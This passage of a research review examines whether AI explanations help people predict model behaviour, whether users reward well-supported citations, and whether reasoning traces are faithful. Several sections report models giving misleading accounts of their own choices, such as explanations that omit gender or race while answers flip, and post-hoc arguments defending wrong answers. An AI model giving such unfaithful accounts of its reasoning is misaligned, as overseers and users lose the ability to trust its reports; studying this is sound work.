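Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage of a model's own explanations to privileged self-knowledge, information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for such knowledge in a different way in *Would this change your answer?* and found no sign of it. Their system searches mostly real user conversations for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function that produces random numbers. The function's two inputs had the misleading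 names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Training greatly improved the predictions, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well. This comparison used two 8-billion-parameter models and yes-or-no predictions, so it doesn't rule out the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found in written explanations from larger models. But it weakens the case that self-knowledge explains that advantage.

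The untrained models predicted their own behaviour poorly. Karvonen and colleagues gave two Qwen models prompts with a hint and asked whether their answer would change without the hint. The smaller model answered "yes" almost every time, whether or not this was true, and the larger one almost always answered "no". When models were trained to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

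### When every predictor is misled

In one dilemma used by Mayne and colleagues, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men on board, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have expected both models to choose the barrier again.

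The men die in both versions, so gender may have influenced the choice, though neither explanation mentions it. However, each model answered each question only once, so one of the two answers could have been due to chance. Mayne and colleagues checked for chance in two other models by sampling many answers. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a normalized gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using the model's explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the failed predictions, but not most.

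Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Across the models they report on, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations met this definition. Some predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too, so these figures probably overstate how often explanations caused the errors.

Some of these failures are omissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as a manager earned more than $50,000 a year in 1994, citing mainly her occupation. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with an otherwise identical profile did not. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across the whole income dataset, though, changes in education and occupation were linked to more misleading explanations, but changes in race, sex or age were not.

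### Prediction without the cause

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers even if it gives the wrong cause. Suppose a model uses job level to predict whether employees will leave, but its explanations cite salary. Senior employees usually earn more, so an observer who relies on salary will mostly predict the model's answers correctly. To expose the mistake, an experimenter would have to change salary or job level while holding the other fixed.

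Mayne and colleagues take related profiles from existing data, partly to avoid implausible combinations such as an executive with a very low salary. This keeps the questions realistic but makes it harder to separate causes that normally occur together. Matton and colleagues edit one concept at a time, which makes such causes easier to separate but can produce implausible combinations. A high simulatability gain is therefore good evidence that an explanation gives an observer information about the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that it identifies the actual cause.

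Mayne and colleagues also collected no user ratings, so we can't tell from their results whether people prefer the explanations that improve predictions. Their main tasks all have two possible answers, which makes predicting the model's answer much simpler than predicting most of what people ask chatbots to write.

### Summaries and medical advice

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, instead test whether a new output contains the points that the explanation would lead a reader to expect. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into separate points and writes new inputs to which they should apply. Annotators confirm that the points do apply, then check the model's new output:

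*Precision = expected points that appear in the new output ÷ all expected points*

If, according to an explanation, a summary should include the key event and a quotation, but the model's summary of a new article includes only the event, the explanation's precision is 50%.

Limpijankit and colleagues applied this to GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of news summaries and of advice on medical questions. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for the summaries, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the output, but only 0.51 to 0.59 for the medical advice. They suggest that advice is harder to predict because one detail can change it. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly, but if they add that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, they might be told to stop taking it.

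The high score for summaries is weak evidence that the explanations helped readers predict what the model would do. The researchers had told the model to keep these explanations abstract, and almost any summary of a news article includes the key event. Without a comparison group that saw no explanation, we can't tell how much the explanations improved readers' predictions.

The medical scores have a different weakness. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for summaries, and only 52 of its 90 new medical questions fitted the explanation. But when Limpijankit and colleagues included the original explanation in the prompt for the new output, precision rose to 1.00. The method can therefore detect when an output follows its explanation, which suggests that many of the medical answers did not follow theirs.

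### Predictions by people

Mayne and colleagues measured gains for observers that were themselves models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how it would answer a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700 in each condition, which could easily be chance.

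The participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this increase may come from seeing the same question twice, because they always saw the explanation the second time. But the participants clearly thought they could predict GPT-4 much better than they actually could.

In the same study, model judges gained far more from explanations, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. On questions that people also answered, the model judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found better agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators, about as high as the agreement among the annotators themselves. But those annotators had passed a qualifying exam and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies, so they probably resembled a careful model more than they resembled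 ordinary users.

The participants' notes show that explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't discuss, participants had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation of a mail carrier's risks compared the job with more dangerous ones, and a participant took this as a sign that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

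## Do users prefer answers whose citations support them?

Although users can open the pages that an answer cites, the audit of four search engines by Liu and colleagues found that they tended to favour answers that were less well supported by their citations.

In February and March 2023, the researchers put 1,450 queries to each engine. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Annotators rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each answer was helpful and informative, then judged its citations. The ratings averaged 4.50, but citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and only 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence (precision).

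| Search engine | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Across the four engines, citation precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. YouChat had the highest usefulness ratings, although its citations were the least accurate and fully supported only one sentence in nine. Bing Chat, which had the most accurate citations, had the lowest ratings.

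That correlation is calculated from only four pairs of averages. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation this strong, in either direction, about one time in 25. The ratings also ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62, and the engines differed in much more than their citations. A correlation between averages doesn't show that anyone, given two answers to the same question, would choose the one with worse citations.

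Liu and colleagues think the cause is copying. Bing Chat's sentences were much closer to the wording of their sources than those of the other engines. Copying from a source raises citation precision, but the copied sentence may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which were accurately cited but of little use. If this explanation is right, annotators rated Bing Chat lower because its answers didn't address the question, and the accuracy of its citations had no direct effect on the rating. The annotators also gave that rating before they judged the citations.

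### How votes become coefficients

Later studies compare two answers to the same question. A user sees the answers side by side, without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one. Researchers usually analyse the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and uses the difference in strength to predict the winner:

*Probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = strength of A − strength of B*

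Two equally strong models each win half the time. To find out whether users favour some feature of an answer, such as its number of citations, researchers add a term for it:

*d = strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in the feature*

A computer then finds the strengths and the coefficient γ that best fit the votes. A positive γ means that answers with more of the feature tended to win, after allowing for which models wrote them.

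Researchers first put the difference on a common scale, normally so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical gap between two answers. A coefficient of 0.2 then means an answer one standard deviation ahead on that feature would beat an otherwise equal answer 55% of the time. The coefficient doesn't give the effect of one extra citation.

### Votes from the public

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes in spring 2025 on a public website of the same name, where users put their own questions to models that could search the web. Users asked for a simple fact only about a fifth of the time. Otherwise, they asked for things like recommendations, analysis or troubleshooting.

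Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 800 conversations, about 100 from each of eight kinds of request. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched each claim with its citation, then labelled the cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. The number of claims with a supporting citation had a coefficient of 0.285, which corresponds to winning 57.1% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. The number with an irrelevant citation had a coefficient of 0.273, which corresponds to winning 56.8% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

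They also stress that the result is only a correlation. Answer length is an obvious confounder, because longer answers contain more claims and so more citations of both kinds. Length had a coefficient of 0.334, larger than either citation coefficient, and the published description of the support analysis mentions no adjustment for it. Some of users' apparent preference for irrelevant citations may therefore be a preference for longer answers.

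In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) reanalysed the votes with answer length and number of citations in the same statistical model. Both still predicted which answer won, so length alone doesn't explain the preference for more citations. However, the effect of citation count was no longer significant among the 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news, perhaps partly because there were fewer votes. The political leaning and rated quality of the news outlets made no detectable difference to the votes.

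Labelling errors are a better explanation than length for the similar coefficients of supporting and irrelevant citations. If the judge often confuses the two kinds of citation, each count becomes a mixture of both, and their coefficients move closer together. Length would instead tend to raise both coefficients. Miroyan and colleagues had experts check some of the labels but report no error rate. They also found that some "irrelevant" citations were near misses, where the page covered a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond its source. A user who opened such a page might reasonably think that it backed the answer.

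The sample is also small enough that users could have a modest preference for supporting citations that this analysis couldn't detect. Even if all 800 conversations had a clear winner, each coefficient would have a standard error of at least 0.07, and the difference between them would be uncertain by about 0.2 either way. The coefficients are standardized, so if answers typically differ by four supporting citations but only two irrelevant ones, similar coefficients mean that each irrelevant citation is associated with about twice as large an advantage as each supporting one.

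### Experiments that add or swap citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations cause people to trust an answer by choosing at random who saw them. Each of the 303 participants asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4, cut to at most three sentences, with zero, one or five citations.

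Some participants saw "valid" citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Nobody checked whether those pages supported the answer. Other participants saw random citations, which were links found for other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon could link to a page about income tax. Both kinds appeared as plain numerals such as [1], and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over the numeral.

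Answers with valid citations scored 0.39 points higher than answers with none, after adjusting for age, education and similar factors. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with valid ones. Answers with five citations scored no higher than answers with one.

Subtracting one figure from the other suggests that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations. Ding and colleagues say that trust increased even with random citations, but they don't test this difference across all the answers. Their group sizes and the spread of the ratings imply a standard error of about 0.11, so the true difference could easily be zero. When they looked only at the random-citation answers that participants had checked, they found no significant difference in trust from answers without citations.

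The lower score for random citations is puzzling because participants rarely looked at where the numerals led. They checked citations in 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where checking means only moving the mouse over a numeral. Valid and random citations looked the same to anyone who didn't check, so the whole difference of 0.27 points should come from the tenth of answers that participants checked, which would require a gap of about 2.7 points among those answers. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so checked answers with valid ones would have had to average more than 10, the top of the scale. Participants who had seen an odd link might also have marked down later answers, but Ding and colleagues looked for such a decline and found none.

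Chance is a more likely explanation. The published analysis treats the ten ratings from each participant as independent, although some people rate everything generously. Only 87 participants saw random citations and 110 saw valid ones, so a few generous raters could shift the averages. If two ratings by the same person correlated at 0.3, an invented but plausible figure, the standard errors would nearly double. The benefit of valid citations over none would then be 2.3 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of about 2, while the penalty for random citations would be 1.6. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that citations raise trust, but weak evidence that their relevance matters.

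Ding and colleagues also found that participants trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Their abstract says that trust decreases when people check, but the theory behind the study suggests that people check sources because they already doubt the answer. Participants chose when to check and rated each answer only once, so the data can't establish which came first. Trust didn't decline after a participant had seen a random link, which fits the second account somewhat better. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to choose at random which participants check.

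Checking sources can help people even if it doesn't change their average trust. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their answers. People who checked the sources got better at telling when to rely on the AI, though some still relied on it too much.

A much larger experiment also suggests that people respond to the presence of references and may not notice a bad one. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults the text of nine answers from Google's AI search. One group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. References raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer. For each question, participants in the group with references saw either the original set or one where the researchers had replaced a reference with a broken,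 invalid or invented one. The replacement made no detectable difference to trust.

Because the wording of the answers was identical, the increase in trust must come from the references. The comparison between good and bad references is less conclusive. Li and Aral changed only one reference per answer, and only for seven of the nine questions, because the original answers to the other two already had invented references. People didn't react to one bad reference in a set, but they might have reacted if every reference had been bad. When Li and Aral analysed the nine topics separately, references raised trust significantly on only three.

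*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) describes a small study in which twelve students used nine AI systems and evaluated the answers. The students seldom looked at references, even when their task was to judge accuracy. For every system, they hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for Qwen, whose references the researchers had scored as the least accurate.

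### Votes from researchers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up SciArena, a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature. Their initial data consist of 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. A typical question is about the current challenges in characterizing large RNA molecules for drug development. For each question, both models write their answers from the same 30 extracts from scientific papers.

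The model o4-mini labelled the citations, using one category for those that supported the answer and another for those that were irrelevant or contradicted it. The table compares the results with those from the public site. Each percentage is the chance that an answer one standard deviation ahead on that feature beats an otherwise equal answer.

| Feature | Public users (Search Arena) | Researchers (SciArena) |
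|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.285 (57.1%) | 0.155 (53.9%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 (56.8%) | −0.154 (46.2%), including contradicting ones |
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55.2%) | 0.039 (51.0%) |
| Length of answer | 0.334 (58.3%) | 0.141 (53.5%) |

Researchers favoured answers with more supporting citations and disfavoured answers with more bad ones. They gave much less weight to the number of citations and the length of the answer. These too are correlations. A model that misreads a paper may make other mistakes in the same answer, and researchers may be voting against those.

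In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, leaving out ties and answers without citations. They used an extended Bradley-Terry model in which the effects could vary between subjects, types of question and pairs of models, and adjusted for the length of each answer and how much of its content was missing from the other one. They found that researchers preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations.

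They measure variety with a formula from information theory:

*Diversity = −Σ p × log₂(p)*

Here p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a particular source, and the sum runs over all the sources. Suppose one answer cites four papers once each. It has four citations and a diversity of 2. Another answer cites one of those papers five times and the other three once each, so it has eight citations and a diversity of 1.55. Researchers would tend to prefer the first answer, both for its fewer citations and for its higher diversity.

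Hou and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5). The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by about 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive coefficient for the number of citations in largely the same votes, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because answers with more citations often cite more papers. When Hou and colleagues hold diversity fixed, more of the remaining difference in the number of citations comes from citing the same papers again.

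Hou and colleagues found the same preferences in ResearchQA, a second set of scientific questions with votes from PhD-level annotators. The effects there were larger, at 11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for the number of citations, but the set had only 169 usable comparisons. The annotators also penalized answers by 10.1 points when the numbered citations didn't match the reference list.

A reader can notice repetition, variety and a mismatched reference list without opening any sources. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their study is not evidence for or against the preference for supporting citations. They also warn that experts may take shortcuts when they assess citations.

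### Why do the results differ?

None of these studies showed the same answers to researchers and the general public, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from expertise, though some of it very probably does. SciArena's answers name the authors and year of each paper in the text, and a researcher who knows the field may recognize a wrong attribution without looking anything up. Yang describes a separate study in which 21 expert users of AI search commonly noticed citations that misrepresented their sources.

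Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree and people outside technology industries. The comparison combined valid and invalid references, so it doesn't show whether graduates were better at spotting invalid ones.

Access to sources is a less convincing explanation. Hou and colleagues point out that the researchers could consult the cited papers, but users of the public site could presumably open the cited web pages too. How often people open the sources may matter more. Someone voting on a question in their own field, after an hour of training in the task, has more reason to look than someone comparing two chatbots out of curiosity.

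SciArena's design also makes poor citations more noticeable, because both answers draw on the same extracts and Zhao and colleagues remove formatting such as bold text and bullet points. Two answers on the public site can differ in their searches, sources, layout and tone, and any of these may determine the user's vote before they think about citations.

The statistical analyses differ in ways that could exaggerate the contrast between the public and researchers. Zhao and colleagues group irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, and researchers might be penalizing mainly the contradictions. Different models labelled the citations, perhaps with different error rates. If neither support analysis adjusted for answer length, the omission would also raise the public coefficients more, because public users had a stronger preference for long answers. That could make a mild penalty for irrelevant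 citations look like a reward. Length could less easily hide a clear preference for supporting citations over irrelevant ones. The difference between these two coefficients is 0.01 for the public and 0.31 for researchers, and sampling error alone would not readily explain that gap.

Researchers therefore probably reward citation support more than the public does, though how much more is uncertain. A better test would show both groups pairs of answers that differ only in whether the sources support the claims, and record which sources each participant opens.

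### What model judges reward

Hou and colleagues also asked four open models to choose between the same pairs of answers the researchers had seen. Three were general models, and the fourth, Skywork, was trained to judge answers. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, in percentage points. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

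| Judge | Citation diversity | Number of citations | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.78 | −3.55 | −1.21 (n.s.) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.47 | −2.07 | +10.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.15 | +1.41 (n.s.) | +11.07 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.18 | −0.44 (n.s.) | +9.35 |
| Skywork 70B | +7.04 | −12.82 | −0.04 (n.s.) |

All four model judges preferred varied citations more strongly than the researchers did. Skywork heavily penalized answers with more citations, while two of the other judges ignored the number. The three general models favoured longer answers, but neither Skywork nor the researchers showed a clear preference about length. On ResearchQA, the annotators strongly disliked mismatched reference lists, but the model judges did not.

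These judges saw the answers but not the cited papers. Hou and colleagues tested what the judges respond to by altering the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and leaving its text unchanged. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong years in the past lowered it more than years in the future, although a future publication year is obviously wrong.

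Swapping the web addresses among the references lowered the preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for two of the four judges. Yet this was the only change that would take readers to the wrong paper when they clicked a link. The judges noticed errors in a reference's appearance more readily than they noticed wrong links.

More capable judges also often disagree with researchers. Zhao and colleagues tested a range of models on 2,000 of their comparisons. The best, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the researcher 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate sample, two researchers from the same field agreed 82% of the time. Hou and colleagues recommend giving model judges access to the cited documents, since a judge that sees only the answer cannot read the sources.

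## Do users rate faithful accounts of reasoning as more helpful?

To answer this question directly, researchers would have to test how faithful each explanation is and ask users to rate it. The closest studies instead compare texts from different sources, such as a model's reasoning trace and an argument that another model wrote later, and assume that the trace is more faithful. On that assumption, people tend to prefer the less faithful text. But the texts also differ in length, order and clarity, which could explain the preference.

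### Helpfulness ratings in five groups

To compare kinds of explanation, Palod and colleagues randomly assigned their high-school graduates to five groups of 25. Participants judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one of these texts:

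- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini
- a post-hoc explanation in which DeepSeek V3 argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided post-hoc explanation in which DeepSeek V3 argued for and against the answer

After judging an answer, participants who had seen one of these texts answered a yes-or-no question: "Did the AI reasoning help you understand how the model reached its answer?" This question is narrower than whether an explanation was helpful in general. It is close to asking about faithfulness, since an unfaithful explanation can't really show how the model reached its answer.

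| What participants saw | Rated helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

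The last column is calculated from the two acceptance rates and differs slightly from the published accuracy figures. The percentages imply that the analysis included 24 people, not 25, in the answer-only and two-sided groups.

Participants were far more likely to say that the post-hoc explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer than to say this about the trace. The gap of 26.5 points is about six standard errors if the ratings are independent. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar, but even if that doubled the standard error, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

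### Did the explanations increase false trust?

The answer-only group accepted 110 answers, of which 52 were wrong, so its false trust was 47.3%. Someone who accepted answers at random would average 50%, because half of the answers were wrong. None of the groups did much better than that.

Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. In their table, though, false trust was highest with no explanation, and all four kinds of text lowered it. They suggest that the group shown only answers did badly because its members knew too little to judge an answer on its own, but the other groups came from the same population.

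They also conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers. The figures partly support this for the post-hoc explanation, which raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. They don't support it for the trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones.

They also conclude that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. But the summary did both too, by 5.6 and 3.2 points. The trace also did both, though it increased rejections of wrong answers by only 0.2 points.

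The two-sided explanation had the lowest false trust, but its advantage over no explanation was 6.4 points, with a standard error of nearly 7. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests, and the groups are too small to establish which format best helps people reject wrong answers.

The results also varied with whether participants thought they could solve the problem. When they thought they might solve it with more time, the two-sided explanation did best, with 64.0% correct judgements and 35.7% false trust. When they said they could not solve it, the trace did slightly better than the two-sided explanation, with 58.9% correct judgements against 56.7%, and 43.9% false trust against 45.9%. The study was designed around people who can't check the answer themselves, and for them the trace, which people rated least helpful, was at least as useful as any other format.

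### What did the ratings respond to?

The published percentages are enough to calculate how often participants rated each text as helpful, depending on whether they accepted the answer and whether it was right.

| Share rated helpful | Accepted answers | Rejected answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 21% | 62% | 51% |
| Summary of the trace | 85% | 35% | 66% | 62% |
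| Post-hoc explanation | 87% | 75% | 84% | 82% |
| Two-sided explanation | 75% | 68% | 76% | 69% |

Most of the gap between the trace and the post-hoc explanation comes from answers that participants rejected. People who rejected an answer still usually said the post-hoc explanation had shown them how the AI reached it, but seldom said this about the trace. A confusing trace may have led people to reject the answer, or people who had already decided the answer was wrong may have been reluctant to call the trace helpful.

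Palod and colleagues argue that people get worse at detecting wrong answers as explanations become more convincing. Their results for traces are consistent with this, since participants judged 55.8% of answers correctly when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% when they didn't. But with the post-hoc explanation, participants were more accurate when they found it helpful (59.6%) than when they didn't (50.0%). The same was true of the two-sided explanation.

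DeepSeek V3 was given only the problem and R1's answer, not R1's trace, and was told to explain why the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, DeepSeek V3 had to argue for a result that R1 had reached through some mistake. The two models come from the same company and may sometimes make the same mistake, but otherwise such an argument could hardly describe what R1 had done. Participants still said 82% of the time, almost as often as for right answers, that the explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

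### Was the trace the more faithful account?

Palod and colleagues did not test whether any of these texts were faithful. They call the trace a supposed "provenance explanation", an account of where the answer came from, and find it ironic that people rated it least helpful. But they cite evidence that traces often fail to represent what a model computes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence of reasoning test whether they reflect the model's decision process, because the existence of a trace alone doesn't establish this.

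A post-hoc explanation can be accurate. Palod and colleagues print all four texts for one problem, the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. In its trace, R1 replaces x with −x and adds the result to the original, which removes the 1 + eˣ. It then integrates by parts and gets the right answer, π²/4 − 2. The trace derives the trick more than once and ends with a passage about how to format the answer. DeepSeek V3's explanation uses the same trick and the same integration, without the repetition. If R1 solved the problem in the way its trace describes, the post-hoc explanation is roughly as accurate as the trace and much easier to read.

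Length may therefore explain some of the trace's low rating, but it can't easily explain why the summary scored 19 points below the post-hoc explanation, since both had a limit of 250 words. In the printed example, the summary skips the integration with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations", while the post-hoc explanation shows each step. So people may have rated how well a text explained the mathematics, even though the question was about the model.

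The two-sided explanation for the same problem supports this reading. Its case against the answer lists errors someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong and choosing option B. These are reasonable things to check, but they don't describe how R1 reached option A. Participants still said 72.4% of the time that explanations of this kind helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

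A planted hint could provide a better test. If a hint changed a model's answer, researchers could show one group an explanation that includes this fact and another group the same explanation without it. The two texts would differ in faithfulness but very little in length or style.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

People can only reward faithfulness directly if they can recognize it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested one part of this ability, which is telling which sentences in a trace influenced a later sentence. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for easy school mathematics problems. To find the influences, they followed this procedure:

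1. They chose a target sentence in the trace.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence and left everything else before the target in place.
3. They had the model write the next sentence again, always choosing the most probable word.
4. Another model scored how similar the new sentence was to the target. A very low score meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a high score meant that it had not.

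Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced it. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without the influential sentence. They chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a scientific education nor experience with AI made a detectable difference, and slower answers were no more accurate.

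Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time. Participants were right more often on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on those from Qwen3-32B (20.9%). Everyone answered the same 50 questions, so these averages depend heavily on which sentences Levy and colleagues included.

The examples raise doubts about whether deleting a sentence is a fair test. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might reasonably pick the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the restatement made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem itself. The same difficulty arises when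 two passages contain the same fact and an experimenter removes only one.

In another problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The trace reaches the right total of $64, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this sentence depended on the one calculating the reduced price of $3, but the correct choice was the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight on to state the total instead of checking it.

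The opening words did influence what the model wrote next, which few readers would have guessed. But Levy and colleagues did not measure whether any deletion changed the final answer. Someone who wants to know why the model answered $64 needs to know about the prices and the arithmetic. If the model would have given $64 with or without the opening words, a reader who ignored them has not misunderstood anything important about the answer.

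Always choosing the most probable word can also exaggerate small effects, because a slight change in probability may replace the whole next sentence. Measuring the change in probability, as Siegel and colleagues did for answers, would help here too.

The procedure also never tests the sentence immediately before the target, because if that sentence were removed, the model would probably write it again. In a calculation, a step often builds most obviously on the sentence just before it, so the 50 questions leave out many of the connections that readers would find easiest to identify.

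The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell from a trace which sentences led to which others, but much weaker evidence that they misjudge which facts or calculations produced the answer. Nobody in the study rated the traces for helpfulness, but readers can hardly rate a trace as more helpful because of connections between sentences that they can't detect.

### Traces that are good for training and hard to read

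A developer can train a small model on the reasoning traces of a larger one. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) examined whether the traces that work best for this are also the ones people find easiest to understand. The questions in the study are about events that overlap in time. In one, the model has to use a list of dated facts to find where else Morus Hasratyan worked while employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where Hasratyan worked from 1964 to 1975.

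Each of four groups of 25 people read one kind of text for five such questions and rated it from 1 to 5. The texts were R1's traces, summaries of the traces, post-hoc explanations based on them, and short traces assembled by a program. The program named the way the two events overlapped and copied the relevant fact.

| Text | Helped me understand why the model concluded as it did | No major gaps in the reasoning | Mental demand |
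|---|---|---|---|
| R1 trace | 3.31 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary of the R1 trace | 4.53 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 4.29 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Trace assembled by a program | 4.86 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

R1's traces came last on every question about understanding, as the raw traces did in the study by Palod and colleagues. The order of the other texts varied more. People here rated summaries a little above post-hoc explanations, but the participants who judged exam problems clearly preferred post-hoc explanations. The questions about dates are simple, so a summary loses little by skipping steps.

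People gave the highest rating for understanding "why the model acted or concluded the way it did" to an assembled trace that no model had written. The trace gives a good reason for the answer, and people seem to have taken that as the model's own reason.

Bhambri and colleagues list two of their rating questions under faithfulness: whether the reasoning has major gaps, and whether it is consistent with the facts in the passage. A reader can answer both without knowing anything about the model, so the questions measure something closer to plausibility than faithfulness.

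In a companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the same researchers trained four small models on each kind of text. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the assembled traces were among the worst. Developers who want accurate small models therefore have a reason to use traces that people dislike reading. This result doesn't show that R1's traces are faithful, because text can be useful for training without describing how R1 reached its answers.

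In another experiment, more relevant to faithfulness, Bhambri and colleagues trained small models on assembled traces that cited the wrong facts but always ended with the right answer. After this training, Llama-3.2-1B wrote that it needed the fact that Hasratyan had worked for a Royal Air Force college in February 1959, then correctly named the History Museum of Armenia. On this set of questions, models with 1 to 2 billion parameters were more accurate after training on wrong traces than after training on correct ones. With 8 billion parameters, accuracy was higher after correct traces (82.0%) than after wrong ones (79.3%).

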